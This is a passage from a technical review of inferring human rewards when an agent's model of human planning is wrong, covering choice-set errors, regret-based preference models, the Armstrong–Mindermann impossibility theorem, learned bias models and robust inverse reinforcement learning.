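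Chan and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. An agent that assumes random error when the person is strongly short-sighted has a large model error, and in both studies, reducing the model error generally improved inference. Chan and colleagues also relied on simulation throughout, mostly in very small environments.

### Wrong beliefs about the available options

An agent can have the right model of how people choose and still be wrong about which options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan presented at a workshop in 2020, tests this error in simulation. The agent watches a person choose a route and compares it with a list of routes it thinks the person could have taken. The study covers only cases where the chosen route is on the list, because otherwise the agent could tell that something is wrong and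 fall back on a safe policy.

It classifies these cases by a letter and a number. The letter is A if the best route on either list was available to the person, and B if it was only on the agent's list. The number is 1 if the agent's list leaves out some of the person's routes, 2 if it adds routes the person didn't have, and 3 if it does both. There is no class B1, because a list that only leaves routes out can't contain a route the person lacked.

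The tests used four 20-by-20 gridworlds, with six random pairs of lists per class in each. The weights on lava and time were unknown. The simulated person always chose the best route available to them, while the agent assumed Boltzmann rationality. In this study, regret is how much less return the agent gets than an agent that knows the person's real options. It can be negative, because a wrong list sometimes leads to a better policy than the right one.

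| Class | Best route available to the person? | Error in the agent's list | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves routes out | 0.04 | 0.49 | – |
| A2 | Yes | Adds routes | −0.04 | 0.49 | – |
| A3 | Yes | Both | −0.001 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| B2 | No | Adds routes | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| B3 | No | Both | 2.06 | 6.38 | 24.73 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list often made no difference to the agent's policy. The mean for B3 was about nine times the mean for B2, but it depended heavily on a few cases. Each class had 24 cases, and the worst one in B3 accounted for half of that class's total regret. Without it, B3's mean would be about 1.07, still nearly five times the mean for B2.

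B3 is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst route on the agent's list. Suppose a person who dislikes lava can take a route with 8 squares of it or one with 20, and takes the route with 8. The agent's list wrongly includes a third route with only 3 squares. The agent assumes β = 1 and has two equally likely hypotheses, that each square of lava is worth −1 to the person or that each is worth +1.

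If the agent's list contains all three routes, the case belongs to B2. The person seems to have passed up the best route, but they also avoided 20 squares of lava, so the agent is 99.9% sure that they dislike it. If the agent doesn't know about the route with 20 squares of lava, the case belongs to B3. The person now seems to have chosen 8 squares of lava over 3, so the agent is 99.3% sure that they like it. An agent that acts on this belief will seek out lava.

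In the A classes, the person's choice is the best on both lists, so the agent can't make this mistake. Errors of type A1 and A2 also cancel out on average. Suppose the person can take a route with 3 squares of lava or one with 8, and takes the one with 3. If the agent wrongly adds a route with 20 squares, it thinks the person rejected that route too. They would have rejected it if they'd had it, so the error only strengthens a true conclusion. If we swap the two lists, the agent doesn't know about a route that the person did reject, and it loses the same amount of evidence as it gained in the first case.

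The general proof uses the same swap. Let R(C, c) be the return the agent gets after interpreting choice c with list C. If the person would make the same choice c from either list, then

regret(person has C, agent assumes C') = R(C, c) − R(C', c) = −regret(person has C', agent assumes C)

If each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse, the average regret is zero. The theorem compares the agent with one that knows the right list but may still have learnt very little from a single choice, so it doesn't imply that every such error is harmless.

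The study concludes that A2 errors tend to help and suggests that a designer who is unsure should give the agent a longer list. The evidence that A2 errors help is weak, since the mean benefit is 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.10. Regret is much larger in B3 than in B2, which better supports the advice because the agent is safer if it doesn't overlook routes that the person rejected.

Random lists are also unlike real oversights. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person took a long route through lava instead. The agent assumed that the person had considered and rejected the better route, and its regret was 0.67, about three times the average for errors in class B2.

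### How people compare two pieces of behaviour

Many systems learn rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person watches two short segments of behaviour and says which is better, and the agent looks for the reward function that best explains these answers. The agent still needs a planner model, because it has to assume how a person with a given reward would compare segments.

The usual assumption is that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment:

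P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(sum of second − sum of first))

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare segments by their regret, which is how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Each step adds the value of the best action in that state minus the value of the action taken, so a segment of perfect decisions has zero regret.

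Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until a traveller reaches a goal. The first segment shows two steps towards the goal, and the second shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. The second segment leaves the traveller four steps farther from the goal than the first does, so it has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

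Knox and colleagues recruited people online to find out which model describes people better, and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary steps cost a dollar or two. The experimenters knew the true reward function because the instructions set the rewards. They excluded participants who had not understood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

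Knox and colleagues tested how well each model predicted preferences that they had not used to fit it. The average log loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model. The regret model was better, but neither predicted people well. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to people's actual answers was about 54% for the partial-return model and about 57% for the regret model.

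The regret model also led to better policies, mostly when data were scarce. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model produced them more often than the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the preferences only to help the partial-return model, and without those, its policies were worse than acting at random.

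Some of the partial-return model's problems remain even when people do compare partial returns. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a gamble is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. Someone who always prefers the larger partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble is worth taking at 11 but not at 9. Random errors in people's answers would help, because they would show how large the differences are.

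Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the partial-return model's predicted comparisons unchanged, as long as the segments have equal length, but it can change the best policy. For example, if each step towards the goal has a reward of -1, adding 2 to every reward makes it 1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

### When the agent mistakes advantage for reward

If people compare regret but the agent assumes partial return, it learns something other than their reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what it learns. Both models add up a number for each step and compare the totals. In the regret model, this number is the optimal advantage:

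A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − max over a' of Q⋆(s, a')

The agent therefore learns an estimate of A⋆ and treats it as a reward. At the fork, A⋆ is 0 for the road and −1 for the bridge. In every state the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximises the sum of advantages still follows the best policy.

This agrees with Skalse and Abate's central theorem if we apply the theorem to comparisons instead of policies. A⋆ is the true reward after potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so people who compare regret answer as the partial-return model predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. The error is harmless as long as the environment stays the same and adding a constant to every reward doesn't matter.

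A⋆ can mislead the agent if the environment changes. After the council repairs the bridge, the learned numbers are still −1 for the bridge and 0 for the road, so the agent keeps taking the road, as an agent that had copied the walker's habit would.

The added constant causes problems when an episode can end at different times. In the example where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. Suppose the agent's estimates are all 1.5 too high. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal this error, but a step away and back now seems to give a total reward of −0.5 + 1.5 = 1. An agent that doesn't discount the future will therefore walk back and forth forever.

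Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that the outcome would depend on loops, segments that begin and end in the same state. If the learned numbers along some loop had a positive total, the agent would never finish. If all loops had negative totals, it would always finish, even when it should keep going. They tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small gridworlds with simulated preferences. In each run, they compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

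The problem is smaller if segments can continue past the end of an episode, with a known reward of zero for each further step, because comparisons then give some evidence about the constant. In 30 larger gridworlds, this brought the highest learned number in each state closer to its correct value of zero, though not all the way. Mistaking advantage for reward also helped agents learn good policies faster than they did from the true reward, because the advantage shows immediately which action is best.

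Knox and colleagues use these results to reinterpret how developers trained ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other language models of 2022 and 2023. People compared single responses, and the developers assumed that these comparisons revealed the reward for each response. They then trained the model to give the highest-scoring response at each turn, as if later turns in the conversation didn't matter. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the scores are rewards. But if people compare responses by regret, the scores are advantages, which already take later turns into account, so picking the highest-scoring response is the right policy. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations.

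*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes partial return as the most common preference model, and says it remains appealing because it makes rewards simpler to learn and so much research builds on it. The paper also cites 2024 work that found that the main method of training language models from preferences can be derived from either model.

This reinterpretation is an argument about training methods, not an experiment on how people judge a chatbot's responses. It also justifies using the scores only to choose the best response at each turn. If a developer added up the scores over a whole conversation, the unknown constant could lead the model to prolong conversations or cut them short, regardless of what the user wanted.

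## Can the planner be learned together with the reward?

Agents in Chan and colleagues' simulations often benefited from information about a person's bias, but the researchers had to supply it. If an agent could learn both the planner model and the reward from behaviour, designers would not need a correct theory of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both, and argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

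### Five explanations of a week's lunches

Suppose a person wants soup every day, and soup is worth 1 to them and pasta 0. They eat soup from Monday to Thursday, but on Fridays the canteen swaps its two counters, and the person walks to the usual one out of habit and gets pasta. An agent that watches for long enough will know this policy perfectly. It then has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

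The table shows five ways to do this, and all five predict the person's lunches without error. The last column gives the true value lost per week if the agent orders lunch to maximise that row's reward.

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent orders | Regret per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, except for a habit on Fridays | Soup 1, pasta 0 | Soup every day | 0 |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for the dish the person eats that day, 0 for the other | Soup on four days, pasta on Friday | 1 |
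| Indifferent: outputs the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for both dishes | Either dish, by tossing a coin | 2.5 |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the dish the person eats that day, 0 for the other | Pasta on four days, soup on Friday | 4 |
| Anti-rational, except for a habit on Fridays | Soup −1, pasta 0 | Pasta every day | 5 |

The first row is the truth. Under the greedy explanation, the person wants everything they do, so the agent copies Friday's mistake. In the last row, the person dislikes soup but is so bad at getting what they want that they eat it four days a week. An agent that believes this has a normalised regret of 1.

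The general theorem follows from the existence, for any policy, of an indifferent planner that outputs that policy whatever the reward is. Any reward function is therefore compatible with any policy under some planner, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Observing the person in more environments doesn't separate the planner from the reward, although it can reduce the ambiguity that remains under a correct planner model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that inferred rewards carry over to new environments if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent, even when the behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. Such results require a known planner. If the planner is unknown, more environments only mean that the policy covers more situations, and an indifferent planner, which ignores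 the reward, can output that policy too.

A Bayesian agent has the same difficulty. To calculate how likely a policy π is under a reward R, it has to add up over all possible planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ over p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

It can't do this without a prior P(p) over planners, and no amount of behaviour will supply one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017). If any reward function with values between −1 and 1 is possible, then every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. At a single lunch, the largest possible regret is 2, from eating a dish worth −1 instead of one worth 1. An agent that orders soup could have a regret of 2. Tossing a coin to choose the dish limits the expected regret to 1, and no other policy has a better worst case.

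In a review published by NeurIPS (2018), one of the paper's reviewers thought this part added little to the earlier result, which has a corrupted reward signal in place of the biased planner. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the main contribution.

### The simplicity argument

Most of the planners in the table look contrived, so an agent that prefers simple explanations might seem likely to avoid them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

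They start by showing that no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that outputs a planner and a reward becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If this instruction takes a bits, then

K(policy) ≤ K(planner, reward) + a

We can also turn a program for the policy into a degenerate explanation. For the indifferent planner, we add an instruction to ignore the reward, and set the reward to zero. For the greedy planner, we define a reward of 1 for obeying the policy and add a short loop that finds the action with the highest reward. If these additions take at most b bits, then

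K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(policy) + b ≤ K(planner, reward) + a + b

This holds for every planner-reward pair that explains the behaviour, including the simplest. The degenerate explanations are therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest explanation.

Reversing an explanation also takes only two minus signs, which turn a program for the true planner and reward into one for the anti-rational planner and the opposite reward. The two explanations therefore have almost the same complexity, but acting on the second leads to the worst possible outcome.

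Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also needs the true explanation to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture but don't prove. Their main reason is that a true explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In the anchoring bias, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to reproduce the size of the effect for each. The degenerate explanations don't need this detail, because a greedy person never makes a mistake and an anti-greedy person makes the same mistake at every step.

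People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about which choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the right split between planner and reward depends partly on who is judging, describing it takes extra bits, because it includes information that isn't in the behaviour.

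### Does the argument work?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. We could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true explanation, which would make that explanation the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which the instructions above are short.

The length of the degenerate explanations matters a great deal because, under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. A degenerate explanation 20 bits longer than the true one starts out about a million times less likely, even if 20 bits is a tiny fraction of the whole program. The NeurIPS reviewer complained that an earlier version of the paper put no upper limit on the constants in its theorems.

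The argument therefore depends on the unproved step that the true planner and reward take more bits to describe than the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour. If that shortest program consists of the true planner applied to the true reward, the indifferent planner must contain the whole program plus some extra instructions, so the true explanation is simpler. This is possible even though human biases are complex, because the behaviour reflects the same biases and is complex too. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons for the step, but these don't settle whether it is true.

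The argument also seems to prove too much. We could "explain" the history of the universe by laws that do nothing and initial conditions that already list every event. This explanation is about as simple as the history itself, but few people would conclude that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

The comparison with physics fails in one respect. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that choosing wrongly between general relativity and an equivalent rival makes no practical difference, because the two theories always make the same predictions. The five explanations of the lunches also make the same predictions, but an agent that acts on one of them loses between 0 and 5 per week, depending on which it chooses. No further observation can change their relative probabilities, so an agent whose prior favours the wrong explanation will never correct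 the error.

The two sides also differ about what a reward function is. If people's brains contain something like a reward and a planner, a search for the shortest program might find them. If "reward" is only a useful way to describe people, the shortest program may have many parts, and someone will have to decide which parts are wants and which are sources of error. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* is closer to the second view. It argues that we ascribe preferences to people to find out what we should satisfy, not to predict them better.

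Even an agent that found the right parts could get the sign of the reward wrong. Suppose the shortest program contains a hunger signal and a planner that picks whatever reduces it. An agent that doesn't know hunger is unpleasant could conclude that hunger is the reward and that the person is very bad at maximising it. The agent would then starve the person to increase the reward. A preference for short programs hardly helps, because "minimise hunger" is about as short as "maximise fullness".

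Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time also counts, the indifferent planner still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it must check the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can avoid the delay if it can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone still permits the indifferent planner with zero reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone still permits the greedy one. Requiring both to be equally complex excludes these two explanations, but still permits a mixture that is indifferent on some days and greedy on others.

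### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

The lunch example needs at least three assumptions. If we assume that the person usually gets what they want, we can discard the last two rows of the table. The greedy explanation, in which the person always succeeds, still remains. We can discard it by assuming that a dish is worth the same every day, so that the person must be making a mistake either on Fridays or on all the other days. The indifferent explanation is consistent with both assumptions, because someone who doesn't care what they eat makes no mistakes. We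 can conclude that the person prefers soup only if we also assume that they care about the choice.

Any of these assumptions could be false. If the person really liked pasta on Fridays, the greedy explanation would be right, and an agent that assumed constant tastes would wrongly correct their Friday lunch.

Even if an agent assumes that people are rational, it may not be able to tell which of two opposite rewards is right. In another example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Her choice is rational if she wants money and believes, from the cards, that she will win. It is also rational if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and believes, from his confidence, that he has the better hand.

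We could tell the two apart by looking at how Alice reached her decision, if we knew what the parts of her reasoning stood for. In practice, we would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. That test also relies on a normative assumption, for instance that she wants the same thing in both hands.

### Learning biases with a neural network

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) tests how well an agent can learn the planner if it makes a few assumptions of this kind. The planner model is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The layers of this "value iteration network" imitate a standard planning algorithm, which repeatedly updates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours. Gradient descent can learn the planner when the rewards are known, the rewards when the planner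 is known, or both together.

The agent always assumes that a person plans the same way in similar environments, so it uses a single network for all tasks. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said he couldn't give this assumption a formal meaning, because a planner that does something different in every environment is technically still one planner. In practice, the assumption relies on neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns.

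Shah and colleagues compared two algorithms, which add different assumptions:

- Algorithm 1 assumes that the agent knows the person's reward in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then freezes it and infers the rewards in the other tasks. This rules out an anti-rational planner, which would predict the wrong behaviour wherever the agent knows the reward.
- Algorithm 2 has no known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network on simulated optimal behaviour, infers rewards with that planner, and then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit what the person does. The adjustment starts from an optimal planner, so it is less likely to end at a degenerate one.

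The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids with seven reward squares, and sometimes a move took them sideways instead of in the direction they chose. Some were optimal, some short-sighted, and some overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other two types were hyperbolic discounters. The naive type heads for a large reward and gives in to a smaller one on the way, while the sophisticated type foresees the temptation and takes a detour around it. Each of the six types was simulated with and without Boltzmann noise.

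The agent saw 8,000 policies. In Algorithm 1, it was given the true reward for 7,000 of them and had to infer the other 1,000 rewards. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner collects when it optimises the inferred reward. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational people and didn't adapt it further. They also tested an exact planner built for optimal behaviour.

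| Planner model | People without noise | People with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network far outweighs this benefit. They base this conclusion on the results for the optimal person, for whom the exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%.

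The full results support that conclusion only for people without noise. For them, the exact planner averaged 96%, even though five of the six had a bias that it ignored. This is partly because the agent mostly needs to find the best square in these grids, and a biased person often still goes there. When people were noisy, the exact planner did far worse than either learned planner, and it scored only 9% for the person whose only fault was noise. An exact planner that allowed for noise would be a fairer comparison. Shah told Filan that someone who assumed Boltzmann rationality wouldn't need the network and would get better results than with it.

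Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than they did. Algorithm 1's whole advantage comes from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom it scored about 99% and Algorithm 2 about 76%. Over the other ten people, both averaged 88%. Shah and colleagues think Algorithm 2 benefits from starting with an optimal planner, which is nearly the right model for most of these people.

Without that starting point, Algorithm 2 collected only 3% of the available reward but predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the optimal person's actions, compared with 64% for the full Algorithm 2. The exact planner predicted only 26%, though its inferred reward earned 98% of the available reward. The prediction scores are low partly because several actions are often equally good. Choosing the planner model by its predictions would therefore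 have produced the worst inferred reward, as the impossibility theorem gives us reason to expect.

### What other learned planners have to assume

To use Algorithm 1 with real people, researchers would need tasks in which they know what people want. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. For someone who maximises expected utility, doubling the chance of winning exactly doubles the value of the payment, whatever the prize means to them. This design assumes that expected utility is the right standard for judging what the person wants, and that people plan in other tasks as they do in the experiment. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

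A less ambitious approach keeps the Boltzmann model and learns only β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) recommends fitting β separately for each type of feedback, because demonstrating a task may be much harder than comparing two options. In simulations and a study with real people, fitting β improved the inferred rewards, even when people had systematic biases. The experiments also showed that overestimating people's rationality could greatly increase regret. Researchers still need some information about how large the rewards are to separate β from the scale of the rewards. No positive β can represent a person who usually picks the worse of two options, as the canteen visitor does on Fridays.

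An agent can also infer which of a few candidate planners a person uses. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, the agent that avoided misjudging Alice's procrastination considered only two planners, one that is noisily optimal and one that discounts hyperbolically. If Alice had put off her paper because she mistakenly thought it would take only an hour, neither planner would have described her correctly.

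Some researchers want to learn the planner's bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) estimates biases in what people pay attention to. The impossibility result applies here too, because a driver who passes close to a parked car may not have noticed it or may not mind the risk. An observer has to know or assume something about the driver's goals to identify the bias.

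Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier studies that learn how people fall short of optimal behaviour all assume a policy that doesn't change over time. But the canteen visitor might learn about the swapped counters and start eating soup on Fridays. An agent that assumes a fixed planner would then have to explain both the soup and the pasta with that one planner. An agent that expected people to learn could give the later Fridays more weight, provided that experience does bring people closer to what they want.

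Language models are another possible source of planner models. An agent could ask one what a person who wants soup would do in a canteen with swapped counters, and use the answer as its prediction. People also write about why others act as they do and where they go wrong, so a model trained on their writing may learn some of their normative assumptions, which could help the agent separate wants from mistakes. If the model could only predict what people do, the agent would still have to make that separation itself.

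The agent would then have to assume that those judgements are sound and that the model's imagined people behave like real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite two studies that give some reason to doubt the judgements. In one, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In the other, people assessed their own values differently when the questions came in a different order.

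## What can an agent do if its planner model is probably wrong?

An agent can't learn the human planner without assumptions that may be false, so it will usually act on a planner model that is at least partly wrong. If it keeps a probability distribution over rewards, it can ask questions or hedge when it is unsure. But it computes that distribution with the same planner model, and if the model is wrong, more data can make the agent certain of a false reward.

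### Growing certain of the wrong reward

The person with a discount factor of 0.90 chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after ten steps. The agent assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and initially considers it equally likely that the later reward is 2, which is true, or 1, which is false. Its model predicts that the person waits 69% of the time if the later reward is 2 and 48% if it is 1. The person actually waits 42% of the time, so the false hypothesis predicts the choices better. The table shows how the agent's belief changes over a typical series of choices.

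| Choices observed | Times the person waited | Probability that the later reward is 2 | Agent's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | Wait |
| 10 | 4 | 16% | Wait |
| 20 | 8 | 3% | Take the early reward |
| 100 | 42 | 1 in 3.6 million | Take the early reward |

The agent waits as long as it gives the true hypothesis a probability above about 11%, so it chooses correctly before it has seen anything and has a regret of 0.81 after 20 observations.

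In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk described how, as independent observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the real process, even if none of them is right. Here the divergence is 0.005 for the false reward and 0.152 for the true one. A candidate's posterior probability depends on how well it fits relative to the other candidates, so a high probability doesn't mean that it fits well.

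If two candidates are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a person orders soup three times as often as pasta, the other predicts the reverse, and the person orders each half the time. On average the data favour neither, but each soup order multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 3, and each pasta order divides them by 3. An agent that starts with even odds has a 62% chance of being more than 99.8% sure of one of them after 100 lunches.

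Giving each observation less weight only delays the problem. If every choice in the table counted for a tenth as much, the true hypothesis would still have a probability of 18% after 100 choices, but only 1 in 3.6 million after 1,000.

### Noticing that no reward fits

An agent could instead check whether any of its candidate rewards explains the behaviour well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that makes this check while learning household tasks. The paper mainly addresses cases where a person cares about something the robot has no feature for.

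A robot can use a Boltzmann model but treat β as unknown and infer it together with the reward weights. The weights have a fixed length because scaling them up would have the same effect as raising β. If some set of weights explains the person's behaviour, the robot assigns high probability to those weights and to a high β. If no weights explain it, the inferred β is low for all of them. At β = 0, the model predicts random behaviour whatever the reward, so the observation doesn't change the robot's belief about the reward. The robot can then ignore the input, or stop and ask what the person meant.

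In one example, a robot carries a cup, and its reward model has three features: speed, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot assigned high probability to the right weights together with the highest β. A real person's noisier demonstration led to the same weights with a somewhat lower β. When the demonstration instead kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance not included in the features, the robot spread its probability almost evenly over all weights at the lowest values of β.

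People can also correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues compare the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. For an arm with seven joints and λ = 1, β is 3.5 if the squared force exceeds the minimum by 1, and 0.1 if it exceeds it by 35. The robot uses β to estimate the probability that its features explain the push, and it changes its weights less when that probability is low.

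In another example, a robot that knew only about distance from the table received corrections meant to keep a mug upright. With a fixed β, the robot treated the corrections as evidence about distance from the table and began to oscillate. With an estimated β, it largely avoided this mistake, though it still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

The check can't detect an error that doesn't worsen the model's fit. In the delayed-reward example, the false value of 0.77 fits the person's choices perfectly at β = 1, so the agent's confidence would stay high. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit: a robot may explain input about an unknown feature fairly well with the features it has, and treat the rest as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often with richer sets of candidate rewards, and they think only much more input can reveal the mistake.

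A low β is also ambiguous, because the person may be clumsy, have a systematic bias, or care about something the robot doesn't know about. If the robot ignores the input, it avoids learning something false from it, but it also loses whatever it could have learned from a biased person's behaviour.

### Preparing for a different environment

If designers know which part of the model is likely to be wrong, they can make the inference tolerate a range of errors in that part. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for transition probabilities. It considers an expert who demonstrates a task in one environment and an agent that has to perform it in another, for example a self-driving car that learns from someone who drove a different car.

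The agent uses the causal-entropy method and looks for a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. Suppose one action leads to a good place, worth 1 per step forever, and another leads to a bad place, worth −1 per step forever. Both actions always work in the agent's environment, but in the expert's environment the good action leads to the bad place 10% of the time. The expert always chooses the good action. To match the expert's state visits, the agent has to choose the bad action 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces its return from 9 to 7.2.

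Viano and colleagues bound this loss, compared with an agent that learnt from demonstrations in its own environment:

loss ≤ γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

R_max is again the largest reward, and d is the largest total difference, for any action, between the two environments' transition probabilities, summed over the next states. In the example, d is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss of 1.8. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but their example shows only that a loss can grow in proportion to d. Because the bound grows with R_max, it doesn't contradict the theorem on errors in transition probabilities.

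The robust version adds an imaginary opponent during training, who takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst possible move. If α is 0.9 in the example, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the bad place, so the agent learns to choose the good action every time and loses nothing.

The guarantee for the general case is weaker than the one for the standard method:

loss ≤ R_max × (γd + 2(1 − α)) / (1 − γ)²

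In the example, this bound is 38 instead of 18, even though the robust agent does better. Viano and colleagues can improve on the standard bound only when no policy in the agent's environment can match the expert's visits, so in most cases the argument for the robust method depends on experiments.

They tested it in four gridworlds and in a grid whose rewards depended on the distance to coloured objects. They made up to 20% of the expert's moves random, and up to 10% of the agent's. The standard agent's return fell as the expert's environment became noisier, while the robust agent's return usually stayed close to that of an agent that knew the true reward. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust agent sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The main comparisons use the best of four values of α, so they show how well the method works with a well-chosen opponent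 strength. If the opponent is too weak, the loss again grows with the mismatch, and if it is too strong, the agent becomes slightly too cautious.

This method still assumes that the expert plans well for the environment they are in. It doesn't cover a person who wrongly believes that the floor is slippery, because that person's environment is the same as the agent's and only the belief differs. It doesn't address a wrong discount factor either.

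### Combining several kinds of feedback

A planner model for demonstrations may be wrong in a way that a model of ratings is not, so several kinds of feedback could correct one another. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent once it has made enough bad decisions. Each kind has its own model of how people with a given reward respond, and the agent multiplies the resulting probabilities:

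P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × Π over kinds m of P(feedback of kind m | R)

Exact calculation is usually too slow, so they train neural networks to approximate the result.

The experiments tested what happens when the agent's model of one kind of feedback is badly wrong. For demonstrations, the simulated person acted with β = 0.1 while the agent assumed β = 10. For comparisons, the true β was 0.01 and the agent assumed 5. The ratings contained noise that the agent did not model, and the supervisor was much less ready to stop the agent than the agent assumed. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is roughly the return of a policy trained on the true reward. With no errors in its models, the agent that learned from all four kinds of feedback scored 100 in both grids.

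| Feedback with a wrong model | Cliff grid: that kind alone | Cliff grid: all four kinds | Sparse grid: that kind alone | Sparse grid: all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 15 | 38 | 10 | 50 |
| Ratings | 30 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 29 | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| All four | – | 43 | – | 50 |

The combined agent performed well when errors affected only one of the four kinds, unless that kind was demonstrations. Errors in demonstrations alone harmed performance about as much as errors in all four kinds together. These results are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, but a third grid showed a similar pattern.

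In these grids, the agent saw only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The assumed β helps explain how one demonstration could matter so much. If one action is better than another by 1, a person with β = 0.1 still takes the worse one 47% of the time. An agent that assumes β = 10 treats each such mistake as evidence, at about 22,000 to 1, that the worse action is better. When an agent multiplies probabilities, feedback it wrongly believes is almost noise-free can outweigh everything else.

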